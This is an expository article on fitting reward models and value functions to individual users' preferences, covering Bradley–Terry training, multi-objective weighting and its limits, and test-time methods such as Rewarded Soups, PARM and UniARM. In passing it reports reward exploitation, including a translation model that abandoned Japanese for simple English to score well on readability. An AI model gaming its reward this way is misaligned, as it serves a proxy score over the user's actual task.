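# Fitting reward and value functions to individual users: several objectives, a few examples, no retraining

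## Reward models, value functions and users who disagree

Reward models and value functions are learned scores that developers use to steer an AI model towards outputs people like. A reward model gives a finished output a number meant to match human preference. A value function predicts the reward that will follow from an unfinished output or a situation partway through a task. Developers normally fit a single reward model to the pooled judgements of many people, so every user gets an assistant tuned to the same score.

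Users want different trade-offs from the same assistant. They may disagree about whether an answer should be two lines or a full derivation, or whether criticism of a draft should be blunt or begin with encouragement. Retraining a large model for each user costs too much, so researchers have looked for ways to fit the reward or value function to one user from a handful of examples, changing only parts of the ordinary process.

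### Training a reward model from comparisons

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) divides the ordinary RLHF process into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preference data and train a reward model on it. Finally, they optimise the language model against the reward model's scores.

The preference data usually consist of comparisons, each recording which of two responses to the same prompt someone chose. Developers ask for comparisons because people recognise acceptable behaviour far more easily than they can specify it (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*).

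To turn choices into scores, developers need an assumption about how the two relate. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each response a hidden reward r and makes the chance of choosing response A over response B, for a prompt x, depend on the gap between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give each option a 50% chance of being preferred, a lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring option about 73%, and a lead of 3 gives it about 95%. Only the difference between rewards affects the prediction, so adding 10 to every reward changes nothing, and a score of 4 is meaningful only when compared with another score.

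The reward model itself is typically a language model with a small extra layer that converts its internal state at the last token (a token is a word or piece of a word) into one number. Training minimises this loss over the comparisons:

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

If the model scores the chosen response 2 points above the rejected one, the loss is about 0.13. If it scores the chosen response 2 points below, the loss is about 2.13, and the training step pushes the two scores towards the right order. After enough pairs, the model can score responses that nobody has compared. This takes more pairs than one person is likely to have the patience to compare. Lambert gives 33,000 prompts for the reward model behind InstructGPT, the system whose methods OpenAI later used for ChatGPT.

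### From scores to behaviour

The model that produces the outputs is called the policy. In reinforcement learning the policy writes responses to a stream of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the policy's parameters so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The quantity it maximises is

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where y is a response from the current policy π, π₀ is the policy before this training began, and KL measures how far the probabilities of the two have drifted apart. The penalty is there because the reward model is only a proxy, and a policy under strong pressure will exploit its mistakes.

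This objective has an exact solution in an idealised case, and Halpern and colleagues use it to trace errors from the reward to the policy. The best policy gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β). When β is small, small differences in reward produce large differences in behaviour, so a minor error in the reward model can largely determine what the policy writes. With β = 0.1, for example, raising a response's reward by 0.3 multiplies its odds over another response by about 20.

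Best-of-n sampling steers without any of this training. The policy writes n responses to one prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the user sees the highest-scoring one. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, classes it as an inference-time method because the policy's parameters don't change. This is very convenient for personalisation, since the same policy can serve another person as soon as their reward function is swapped in. However, every answer requires n generations, and the method can only select among them, so even a well-fitted reward function can't deliver a short response if none of the n is short.

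### Reward, value and policy on one half-written answer

Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, works with a request for the first ten Fibonacci numbers, a sequence in which each number is the sum of the two before it. Suppose the answer so far runs "0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5". The policy supplies probabilities for what comes next: mostly 8, which is right, and now and then something else. The reward model has nothing to score yet, because its training covered only finished answers. The value function predicts the reward that the finished answer will get:

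V(x, y so far) = E[r(x, y) | x, y so far].

The expectation is over the ways the policy might complete the text, so the value depends on the policy. Suppose a fully correct list earns 1 and any other list earns 0. This fragment then has a value of 0.9 under a policy that finishes correctly nine times in ten, but 0.6 under a careless policy that succeeds six times in ten. Lambert summarizes the difference as two questions, "How good is this whole answer?" for a reward model and "How much reward remains from here?" for a value function.

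An ordinary reward model is a poor substitute for a value function. Nikulkov trained reward models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on a public set of comparisons and tested how often they picked the better of two responses. Their accuracy was 84 to 94% on full responses but only 48 to 60%, close to chance, on the first half of each response. Adding training terms that pull every intermediate score towards the final one raised the half-response figure to 88.9% in the largest model, with no loss on full responses. When such a model scored a response with 10 in place of 8, the running score fell sharply at the wrong number and partly recovered as correct numbers followed.

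A user's preferences affect value estimates through the reward. If one user wants only a list of Fibonacci numbers and another wants the rule explained, the fragment "0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5" has a different value for each of them, even under the same policy. Changing the policy to suit one of them also makes the old value estimates out of date.

### One reward for people who disagree

Fitting a single Bradley–Terry reward ignores differences between the people who supplied the comparisons. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) illustrate the problem in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* with a subjective question on which 51% of users prefer one answer and 49% the other. A system that cannot tell users apart can always give the majority's answer, which leaves 49% of users unhappy every time, or give each answer in proportion to its support, which leaves everyone unhappy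 about half the time.

They then treat the choice as a game. Let z be the chance that a particular user prefers the first answer. A player who must commit before learning who is asking can do no better, on average over users, than the right-hand side below. A player who learns the user's identity first gets the left-hand side:

E[max(z, 1 − z)] ≥ max(E[z], 1 − E[z]).

Knowing who is asking never hurts, but it helps only when some users lean toward one answer and some toward the other. The 51% figure doesn't show whether they do. If 51 users in 100 firmly prefer the first answer and 49 firmly prefer the second, the informed player satisfies everyone and the uninformed one satisfies 51%. If all 100 users are nearly indifferent and each picks the first answer 51% of the time, both players score 51%.

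Pooled comparisons look the same whether users are indifferent between two answers or divided over them. A single reward model fitted to these comparisons treats variation between users as noise around an agreed ranking, as *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) puts it, which is correct only if the users are indifferent. Collecting more pooled comparisons will not show which is the case. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that, without information about who gave each label, no algorithm can reliably recover even the ranking of answers by average reward across types of user. Barreto and colleagues therefore require one addition to the usual dataset, an anonymous identifier for the person who made each comparison.

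With unlimited comparisons and a shared reward model flexible enough to give each response any score, Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by their Borda score, the chance that a random user prefers the response to a random alternative. Halpern and colleagues prove this and show that the ranking therefore favours answers that few people object to over polarising ones. Suppose 51 of 100 users like a three-line answer best, then a one-page answer, then a five-page one, while the other 49 like one page best, then five pages, then three lines. The one-page answer beats a random alternative 74.5% of the time, the three-line answer 51% and the five-page answer 24.5%. The shared reward ranks the one-page answer first, although a majority would have picked three lines. That ranking is a defensible compromise, but it is wrong about what any given member of the majority wants.

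A personal reward may not do better in practice, because the inequality assumes that the system knows each user's leaning, and real systems have to estimate it. In the firm 51 to 49 case, a method that identifies a user's side correctly 60% of the time beats the shared reward. With a 90 to 10 split, the same method does much worse than the shared reward. Barreto and colleagues reach a related conclusion from learning theory, that where users agree, a model that distinguishes between them generally needs more training data to reach the same error. Experimental results are also mixed. Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, contrasts reports of gains from personalised methods with work by Rezk and colleagues (2025), in which baselines without personalisation often matched or beat the personalised methods.

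### Three ways to fit a model to one person

Retraining changes the model's own parameters in response to one user's feedback. It can change a model more deeply than other methods can. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026), a position paper, argues that training-based methods can make changes that prompts struggle to produce, such as changes in how a model reasons. The drawback is the computation and storage that retraining requires. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, add that a large set of parameters can easily overfit the little feedback one user provides, and that retraining has to be repeated as the user's preferences shift.

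Fitting a few numbers per user and freezing everything else takes less computation. The reward-feature model of Barreto and colleagues uses many people's comparisons to train a shared set of scores, then fits only a short list of weights on those scores for each new user. The list takes almost no space to store, but it can only capture tastes that the shared scores can express.

In-context adaptation changes no parameters. The model's input includes the user's past comparisons or other examples alongside the new task, and the model must infer the user's preferences from them. A similar method is already in wide use. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all carry information about a user from one session to the next. However, input space is limited, so a long history has to be summarized, which loses detail.

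The boundaries between these techniques are not sharp. Wang and colleagues propose a form of test-time training, which updates a small set of parameters as the model processes the user's examples. Any of these techniques can act on the reward model, the value function or the policy.

### The argument in five premises

The case for learning personal rewards from a few examples rests on five premises, though methods differ in how much they depend on each. Fitting weights depends heavily on the first two. In-context adaptation needs the third but could do without the first, because a model might in principle learn any pattern in the examples.

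1. **Weights on shared objectives can express a person's preferences.** An objective is one quality with its own score, such as helpfulness or brevity, and a preference weight says how much a user cares about it. Multiplying each score by its weight and adding up (linear scalarisation) gives the personal reward. Kang describes this structure as standard in the personalisation literature. Some experiments cannot test it. In the main simulations of Barreto and colleagues, with a reward model of 2 billion parameters, each simulated user was a rule that liked or disliked each of 13 measurable text features and chose the response with the higher total. For such users the premise is true by construction.

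2. **A few examples determine those weights.** One comparison reveals only which response won. If the winner was shorter, friendlier and more accurate than the loser, the choice leaves open which of the three mattered. A few dozen comparisons have to separate them, where a shared reward model has tens of thousands.

3. **The model reads the examples correctly.** A model that receives comparisons in its input has to register which response the user chose and which they rejected. Wang and colleagues swapped those labels, so that the examples described a user with opposite tastes, and found that reward models built on Qwen and Llama kept the same prediction in 85.95% of cases on average.

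4. **The value function or policy then follows the inferred reward.** A correct personal reward changes nothing until it changes behaviour. Halpern and colleagues warn that good properties in a reward model need not carry over to the policy trained on it. A value function fitted to one reward and one policy can likewise mislead once either has changed.

5. **Predicting a person's choices amounts to capturing what they want.** Researchers mostly judge these methods by how often they predict which response a user will pick. Lambert reviews economists who doubt that choices carry so much meaning. Some hold that people have preferences about their own preferences, others that what looks like a preference may reflect habit, duty or a sense of what is expected. A writer may pick the flattering review of a draft every time and still wish for an assistant that did not flatter. A reward model could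 predict all of that writer's choices and recommend the wrong review.

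## Preferences as weights on several objectives

The idea of expressing what a person wants as a list of weights comes from multi-objective reinforcement learning, which studies agents with several goals at once, such as a dam controller that should generate power, supply farms with water and avoid floods. The field's definitions apply to language models with few changes, and so do the known failures of weights.

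### Scores, weights and the Pareto front

A vector reward gives a response one number per objective, r = (r₁, …, r_d), and leaves open how to combine them. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, call the function that turns the vector into a single number a utility function. Users can agree on every score and still have different utility functions. The simplest kind is linear scalarisation:

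u(r) = w₁r₁ + … + w_d r_d,

where the weights are positive and add up to 1. Each weight says how much one unit of its objective contributes to the total.

Suppose response 1 scores 8 on helpfulness and 2 on brevity, while response 2 scores 5 and 6. For a user with weights (0.7, 0.3), response 1 has a total of 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 2 = 6.2 and response 2 has a total of 5.3. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this user has a 0.71 chance of choosing response 1, based on the difference of 0.9. For a user with weights (0.4, 0.6), the totals are 4.4 and 5.6, and the chance drops to 0.23. Response 1 scores 3 points higher on helpfulness and 4 points lower on brevity, so a user is indifferent when the weight on helpfulness is 4/7, or about 0.57.

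Neither response is better on both objectives. One response dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one, and the responses that nothing dominates make up the Pareto front. A response scoring (4, 5) would be off the front because response 2 scores higher on both objectives. Any user who likes more of both qualities can ignore such a response, but choosing among the responses on the front requires knowing something about the user. A weighted sum ranks every pair of them, even though people may decline to choose when each option is better in some respect, as Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) stress in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*.

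Weighted sums are convenient for value functions because the average of a weighted sum equals the weighted sum of the averages. A value function can therefore predict one number per objective and leave the weights until later. If it predicts that a half-written answer will finish with average scores of (7, 3), that same prediction gives a value of 5.8 for a user with weights (0.7, 0.3) and 4.6 for a user with weights (0.4, 0.6). *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues, 2026) uses the term controllability for a separate property, which is whether a policy changes its behaviour as intended when the weights change.

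### A compromise that no weights favour

A question might have three possible answers, each scored on helpfulness and brevity. A thorough answer scores (10, 0), a terse one scores (0, 10), and a compromise scores (4, 4). All three are on the Pareto front. A user who has two minutes to read and needs something usable would take the compromise, since each of the others scores zero on one objective.

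No weights can reproduce a preference for the compromise answer. With weight w on helpfulness, the thorough answer scores 10w, the terse one scores 10(1 − w), and the compromise always scores 4. At least one of the first two scores is always 5 or more, so the compromise never ranks first.

So two noise-free comparisons are enough to refute the linear model for this user, but fitting the model would not necessarily reveal the problem. If the weights can be any non-negative numbers, the best Bradley–Terry fit to those two choices sets both to zero and gives each response a 50% chance of being preferred. If negative weights are also allowed, both fitted weights will be negative, which would mean that the user dislikes helpfulness and brevity.

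In general, all outcomes with the same weighted total lie on a straight line, or on a flat surface when there are more than two objectives. The best outcome is the last one the line touches as it moves outwards. Where the front has a dent, the line always passes the outcomes inside the dent before it reaches a point on one side, so those outcomes are never chosen. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) applies this argument to language models trained with fixed weights.

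Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, show the effect in a small grid world where a submarine trades the value of a treasure against the steps needed to reach it. The Pareto front has 10 points and is concave throughout. Learning with weighted sums found only the two extreme points across 11 evenly spaced weight settings. Pareto Q-learning, which keeps a set of undominated options instead of a single total, found 9 of the 10.

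How much this matters for language models depends partly on whether the objectives conflict. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) measured how often two reward models agreed on which of two responses from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model was better. Reward models for harmlessness and helpfulness agreed only 26% of the time, far below the 50% expected by chance, so a gain on one usually meant a loss on the other. Those for summary quality and faithfulness agreed about 44% of the time, which left little trade-off to explore. Conflict doesn't prove that the front has a dent, though, because the front can also bulge outwards, in which case every point on it is best for some weights.

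### Average outcomes and single answers

The standard reply to the hard case is that a policy can alternate, giving the thorough answer half the time and the terse one half the time. Its average is (5, 5), which is better than (4, 4) on both objectives. Allowing such mixtures fills every dent in the front. *Panacea* (2024), a method for fitting one language model to many preferences, proves that linear weights recover the whole front when the set of achievable outcomes is convex, meaning it contains every mixture of its members. Lee and colleagues call this condition an idealisation for any single model.

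Even a model that could mix perfectly would not help the user with two minutes to read. That user receives one answer, and every answer scores either (10, 0) or (0, 10), never (5, 5).

The disagreement is over whether to apply the utility function before or after averaging. Suppose the user's utility is the lower of the two scores. For the alternating policy, the utility of the average outcome, u(E[r]), is then 5, but the average utility of the outcomes, E[u(r)], is 0. The compromise gets 4 on both measures. The two measures are always equal when utility is a weighted sum, so a researcher who uses only weights never has to choose between them.

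Hayes and colleagues illustrate the choice with a commute. An employee with flexible hours can be late on some days if other days make up for it, so the average journey matters. If the employer fines every late arrival, each journey has to be good enough on its own. They add that patients would probably object to a treatment plan that picked their medicines at random. The two measures can give extremely different results. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) describes a policy that averages 50% more than another on both objectives but has zero utility in every run.

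People mostly read an assistant's answers one at a time, so the average utility of outcomes is the natural measure. It is also the harder one for a value function to predict. A half-written answer that will end at (10, 0) or (0, 10) with equal chance has the same average scores as one certain to end at (5, 5), so predicting average scores isn't enough to distinguish them. Rewards that arrive over many steps create a second problem. Most reinforcement learning relies on the Bellman equation, which calculates the value of a situation as the next reward plus the value of what follows. Hayes and colleagues show that a non-linear utility invalidates this equation, because the worth of future reward then depends on what the agent has already received. An answer scored once, at the end, avoids this second problem because the utility of its final scores can serve as an ordinary single reward.

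### Other ways to combine the scores

Several other rules can represent the user who needs both qualities. They rate the three answers as follows:

| Rule | Thorough (10, 0) | Terse (0, 10) | Compromise (4, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, equal weights | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Worst score | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Threshold of 3 on each objective | fails | fails | passes |
| Strict priority for helpfulness | first | last | second |
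| Chebyshev shortfall from (10, 10), equal weights; lower is better | 5 | 5 | 3 |

Judging an answer by its worst score ignores its other scores, so (4, 9) is no better than (4, 4). The worst-score rule is also awkward to use in training. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports attempts to build non-linear rules, including a smoothed worst-case rule, into PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. The rules were well motivated in theory but failed in practice. In one variant, the training signal became too noisy for PPO's usual limit on update size to control.

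Using thresholds requires setting a minimum for each objective and each user, and thresholds can't rank answers that all pass or all fail. Smoothing the cut-off removes the ties but brings a different risk. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a simulated work schedule in which three employees share three toxic tasks for 30 days. Each employee adds nearly 1 to the total utility if their monthly dose stays well under 400, and nearly 0 if it goes far over. Maximising the average utility of individual months produced a rotation that kept everyone near the limit. Maximising the utility of the average month produced a schedule that protected two employees at the expense of the least experienced one. Similarly, an assistant that can't meet all its thresholds might abandon one quality entirely.

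Strict priority ranks answers by the most important objective and uses the next only to break ties. It still doesn't select the compromise, but some users think this way about, say, accuracy and style. De las Heras Molins and colleagues note that linear weights can't enforce such a ranking. They can imitate it if the scores move in steps. For example, with whole-number scores from 0 to 10, weights of 0.92 and 0.08 make one point of helpfulness outweigh ten points of brevity. But reward models produce decimals, which make exact ties so rare that a strict rule would almost never use the second objective.

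The Chebyshev rule keeps the weights but applies them to shortfalls. It takes an ideal point z, the best score available on each objective, and picks the answer with the smallest

max over i of wᵢ · |zᵢ − rᵢ|.

With z = (10, 10), the compromise wins for any weight on helpfulness between 0.375 and 0.625. A user whose weight falls outside that range gets one of the extremes, so the weights still affect the outcome.

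Tchebycheff scalarization can be difficult to use in training. *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark for policies that take preferences as input, notes that the ideal point is not readily available in reinforcement learning and has to be estimated during training. *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (Murillo-González, Ali and Liu, 2026) describes severe gradient variance and unstable learning in robotics. Smoothed versions help, and one gave the most robust results in GraphAllocBench on strongly non-convex Pareto fronts.

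The gains are also uneven. In Shah and Jeewa's submarine task, the Chebyshev rule found 3 of the 10 points, one more than weighted sums. In a second grid world, with three objectives, it found 9 solutions and weighted sums found 12. *Harmony Harness* (2026), which uses the rule to improve the software around AI agents, adds that the rule's ability to reach dented regions matters only if the objectives trade off against each other. On one coding benchmark they hardly did, and a single design was best on both objectives.

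Much of this trouble comes from training a policy. Best-of-n sampling avoids it, since only the formula for ranking the responses changes.

A developer can also keep the weighted sum and add objectives to the list. If the lower of the two scores becomes a third objective, the answers score (10, 0, 0), (0, 10, 0) and (4, 4, 4), and weights of (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) give totals of 2, 2 and 4. Mertens and colleagues describe the general technique and note that, with enough features, a linear rule can represent any reward function. The first premise is therefore best read as a claim about a particular list of scores. A longer list makes the premise easier to satisfy but leaves more weights to estimate. Thirteen objectives form 78 pairs, and a few dozen comparisons from a user are too few to determine a separate weight for each pair.

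### What one unit of a score is worth

A weight has meaning only relative to the scale of its objective. If brevity ran from 0 to 100 in the first example, response 1 would score (8, 20) and response 2 would score (5, 60). The user with weights (0.7, 0.3) would appear to value them at 11.6 and 21.5 and to choose response 2 almost every time, even though neither the user nor the responses had changed.

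Training on several rewards at once can fail in the same way without anyone noticing. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) studies GRPO, an algorithm that samples a group of outputs for each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The paper proves that when developers simply add the rewards together, each reward's influence depends on how much it varies. With two unrelated rewards whose standard deviations are 1 and 5, the training signal has a correlation of about 0.2 with the first and 0.98 with the second.

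They then trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to translate English into readable Japanese. Readability scores varied more than accuracy scores. Average readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90, while accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. Eventually the model stopped writing Japanese and answered in simple English, which scored almost perfectly on readability. *CorrGRPO* (2026) gives an example with three rewards in which one accounts for about 91% of the quantity that GRPO uses to rescale the total.

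The usual remedy is to standardise the rewards before adding them, by subtracting each reward's average and dividing by its standard deviation. Ichihara and colleagues do this within each group of outputs, as does *GDPO* (2026). In the translation task, standardisation kept accuracy at 0.66 and readability at 0.69. A GPT-4o-mini judge preferred the resulting output to the original model's 69% of the time, compared with 36% for ordinary GRPO's output against the same original.

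Standardising scores within a group of responses can distort the effect of personal weights. Suppose a prompt has only two candidate responses, with helpfulness and brevity scores of (3, 5.2) and (8, 5.0). Standardising makes the two gaps the same size, so a user with weights (0.4, 0.6) gets the first response, which is 0.2 points briefer but 5 points less helpful. On the original scores, the same weights favour the second response by 6.2 to 4.32. Setting the scale once, from a large and varied collection of responses, keeps the trade-off between helpfulness and brevity the same across prompts.

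Non-linear rules can also depend on where zero is set for each objective. Adding 5 to every brevity score doesn't change the order of weighted sums, but it turns the three answers' scores into (10, 5), (0, 15) and (4, 9), and the worst-score rule now favours the thorough answer over the compromise. Bradley–Terry training determines rewards only up to an added constant, so anyone applying a worst-score rule or a threshold to such rewards must first choose a zero for each objective. Comparisons on one objective at a time don't provide enough information to make that choice.

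## Making a model follow weights that the user states

Suppose a user states weights of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on brevity for every prompt. The direct way to follow them is to run reinforcement learning on the weighted sum of the two rewards. The resulting policy suits only those weights, so a user with weights of 0.4 and 0.6 needs another training run and another copy of the model. Lee and colleagues used 102 GPU hours to train a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model this way for 11 settings of two weights. With three objectives, an equally fine grid has 66 settings.

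Methods that need less compute train the model once, or not at all, and accept any weights afterwards. In most experiments on these methods, researchers simulate the user by supplying a list of weights and scoring the responses with reward models. Such tests can show whether a policy follows the stated weights, but not whether real users like the responses.

Two measures recur in the results, and higher is better on both. Hypervolume is the area (or volume, with more than two objectives), measured from a fixed poor reference point, of the score combinations that at least one of a method's outcomes matches or beats. The mean inner product is the weighted total that the policy earns under each setting of the weights, averaged over settings.

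### Target scores in the prompt

In *Rewards-in-Context*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024) taught a model, without reinforcement learning, what responses with given scores look like, then requested good scores in the prompt.

In the offline stage, reward models score every response in an existing dataset on each objective. The developers standardise the scores, round them to one decimal place and add them to the prompt. A training example consists of a question, scores such as 1.2 for helpfulness and −0.4 for harmlessness, and the response that received those scores. The model learns to predict the response by ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Poor responses are also useful for training because they are labelled with their low scores.

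Few responses in an existing dataset lie near the Pareto front, so an online stage adds more. The developers set a random target for one objective, request the maximum on the others, and have the model write 20,000 responses. Reward models score these, and a filter discards any response that falls below the 70th percentile on every objective. Fine-tuning continues on the rest, together with original examples that pass the same filter.

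At the time of use, a formula converts the user's weights into target scores. The obvious conversion turns a weight of 0.3 into a target 30% of the way up the objective's range, but it performed worse in the tests. Yang and colleagues instead request the maximum for any objective whose weight is at least 1/N, where N is the number of objectives. For the others they use

target = lowest score + N · w · (highest score − lowest score).

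With weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for brevity, the prompt specifies the highest helpfulness score and a brevity score 60% of the way up its range. With equal weights, it specifies the maximum for both, which may be impossible to achieve together. The compromise then depends on what the model learned in training.

A developer could use target scores to request outcomes that cannot be specified with weights, such as the (4, 4) compromise from the previous section. The formula cannot produce the target (4, 4) because at least one weight is always 1/N or more, so at least one target is always the maximum.

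In the original tests with Llama 2 7B, the method reached a better front than reinforcement learning with about a tenth of the computation (153 GPU hours against 1,477 for five weight settings). Lee and colleagues later reran the method on BeaverTails, a dataset of safety-related questions, where it scored lower than the parameter-averaging method Rewarded Soups on both hypervolume and mean inner product. It also took slightly more computation to train, at 20.1 GPU hours against 18.5. When they rescored the same responses with reward models that no method had trained on, its front collapsed, which suggests that the model had learned the quirks of particular reward models.

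### Combining models trained on single objectives

Rewarded Soups (2023) trains one policy per objective, all starting from the same model, and averages their parameters:

θ(w) = w₁θ₁ + … + w_dθ_d.

If a user states weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for brevity, each parameter of the merged model is 0.7 times its value in the model trained for helpfulness plus 0.3 times its value in the one trained for brevity. The result is a single model that runs at ordinary speed. *PARM* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) places Personalized Soups (2023) in the same family because Personalized Soups also trains a specialised model for each preference dimension and then merges their parameters.

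The averaged model is never trained itself, so the method assumes that behaviour changes smoothly as the parameters move from one model to the other. Yang and colleagues found that policies trained separately for each setting consistently beat the averages. Bone Soups (2025) reduces the problem by training the models it averages on mixtures of the objectives, with weights such as (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7). If behaviour changes smoothly, a user with weights (0.6, 0.4) needs 75% of the first model and 25% of the second, because 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.6. In Lee and colleagues' BeaverTails tests of harmlessness against helpfulness, training on mixtures raised the mean inner product from 0.98 to 1.12.

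Multi-objective decoding (2024) keeps the models separate and combines their predictions for each next token:

π(token) ∝ π₁(token)^w₁ · … · π_d(token)^w_d.

Suppose a helpful model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.8 and "Sorry" 0.2, while a harmless model gives them 0.1 and 0.9. With equal weights, the combination gives "Sure" a probability of 0.40. With weights of 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.2 on harmlessness, that probability rises to 0.66.

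The rule follows from the exact solution for the best policy. If each model is the best policy for its own reward, its probabilities are proportional to π₀ · exp(rᵢ/β). Raising these to the powers wᵢ and multiplying gives π₀ · exp((w₁r₁ + … + w_dr_d)/β), which is the best policy for the weighted sum. The rule is exact for whole responses but only approximate when applied one token at a time, because the factor that makes each model's probabilities add up to 1 depends on the text so far.

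Lin and colleagues compared mixing predictions with averaging parameters on questions that set helpfulness against harmlessness, using versions of Alpaca-7B trained on each objective. Mixing predictions scored higher, with a hypervolume of 90.0 against 69.8 and a mean inner product of 2.15 against 1.40. However, it requires running every model for each token. *MATO* (Luo, Vu and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.12 seconds per token for multi-objective decoding and 0.05 for a single trained model.

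### Guiding a frozen model token by token

Both kinds of combination require a trained copy of the main model for each objective, and few researchers can afford to train these copies at 65 billion parameters. Guidance leaves the main model frozen and trains a smaller reward model to adjust the main model's token probabilities. An ordinary reward model is unsuitable because its accuracy on half-finished responses was close to chance in Nikulkov's tests.

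GenARM (2025) gets around this by defining the reward as a sum over tokens:

r(x, y) = Σₜ log π_θ(yₜ | x, y so far),

where π_θ is a second language model. Training uses comparisons and the Bradley–Terry loss, so the second model learns to make chosen responses more probable than rejected ones. Each possible next token then has a score immediately, and the system samples from

π(token) ∝ π_base(token) · π_θ(token)^(1/β).

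A reward model of this form is called an autoregressive reward model. GenARM trains one for each objective and raises each model's probabilities to the power wᵢ/β. It trains the models separately, so they aren't trained to work together.

PARM uses a single reward model whose parameters depend on the weights. It modifies LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that adds the product of two thin trainable matrices, B and A, to each frozen parameter matrix. PARM places a small matrix between the two:

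θ(w) = θ₀ + s · B · W(w) · A,

where s is a constant. One block of W is the same for every user. In the experiments, the other was a 4 × 4 block that a linear layer computed from the weights, so a new user changes only 16 numbers per adapted matrix. Each training step draws random weights and minimises the weighted sum of the comparison losses for the separate objectives.

Lin and colleagues report that, with Alpaca-7B as the frozen model, PARM scored higher than GenARM on both hypervolume (113.4 against 99.3) and mean inner product (2.59 against 0.80). PARM also scored higher when the same 7-billion-parameter reward model guided a frozen 65-billion-parameter Alpaca, with a hypervolume of 121.7 against 114.8 and a mean inner product of 3.46 against 1.81. In a test with three objectives, a 1.1-billion-parameter reward model guided a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model.

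Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *UniARM*, argue that PARM's weight-dependent block entangles features that belong to different objectives. UniARM computes one set of internal features h for all users, then rescales and shifts them:

h′ = (1 + γ(w)) ⊙ h + η(w),

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The vectors γ and η come from a weighted average of numerical representations of the objectives' descriptions. UniARM also adds a loss for predicting which of two responses has the higher weighted total.

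On the same task with the 7-billion-parameter model, UniARM reached a hypervolume of 129.2 and a mean inner product of 3.58, compared with 109.0 and 2.75 for PARM. Without the extra loss, UniARM reached 123.5 and 3.23, so most of the gain came from the new architecture. The advantage was smaller with the 65-billion-parameter model, where UniARM reached 131.8 and 3.76, compared with 120.9 and 3.52 for PARM.

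The size of these gains is less certain than their direction. GenARM's mean inner product was 0.80 in Lin and colleagues' tests and 1.78 in Xie and colleagues', although both used the same dataset and frozen model. Lin and colleagues allowed responses of up to 1,024 tokens, while Xie and colleagues allowed up to 512.

All these methods multiply the rewards by the weights. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment*, instead treat the objectives as players in a game. Each player chooses how strongly to push the frozen model towards particular tokens, up to its reward times the user's weight, and pushing lowers its own payoff. They prove that the game has a single equilibrium policy, which maximises the user's weighted reward minus two penalties. The first is the usual penalty for drifting from the frozen model, multiplied by the number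 of objectives, and the second discourages making any candidate token far less likely than before. The game therefore keeps the weighted sum but produces a more cautious policy.

### Rewards without a reward model

A user who wants answers in the tone of a patient colleague has no reward model for that objective. They can describe the objective and its weight relative to others in the prompt, but the answers may not follow the weights well. Luo and colleagues found that this kind of prompting produced good answers, but their scores were unevenly spread along the Pareto front.

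A frozen model's own probabilities can supply a reward. If adding a description of a preference to the prompt makes a token more likely, the token probably serves that preference:

R_k(token) = β · log [π_base(token | text so far, description k) / π_base(token | text so far)].

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *REAR*, use the same comparison to rank complete answers when the user has stated one preference. Leaving aside an optional discount for later tokens, the score is

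S(y) = (1 − λ) · log π(y | x) + λ · log π(y | x, preference).

At λ = 1, this score is the ordinary log-probability with the preference in the prompt, and larger values of λ give the preference more influence. Suppose answer A has a log-probability of −40 without the preference and −38 with it, while answer B has −36 without it and −37 with it. B scores higher at λ = 1, with −37 to A's −38, but A scores higher at λ = 2, with −36 to B's −38, because the preference made A more likely and B less likely.

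MATO handles several preferences and adjusts their weights while the model writes. It adds up the reward that each preference has earned so far, then sets

w_k ∝ (stated weight k) · exp(−R_k so far / τ).

The system increases the weight of preferences that have received little reward, and τ controls how far the weights can move from those the user stated. The system combines the model's predictions under each description, as multi-objective decoding does, and multiplies the result by the model's predictions under a prompt that lists all the preferences. It then makes 80 small updates to the token probabilities to strengthen the effect.

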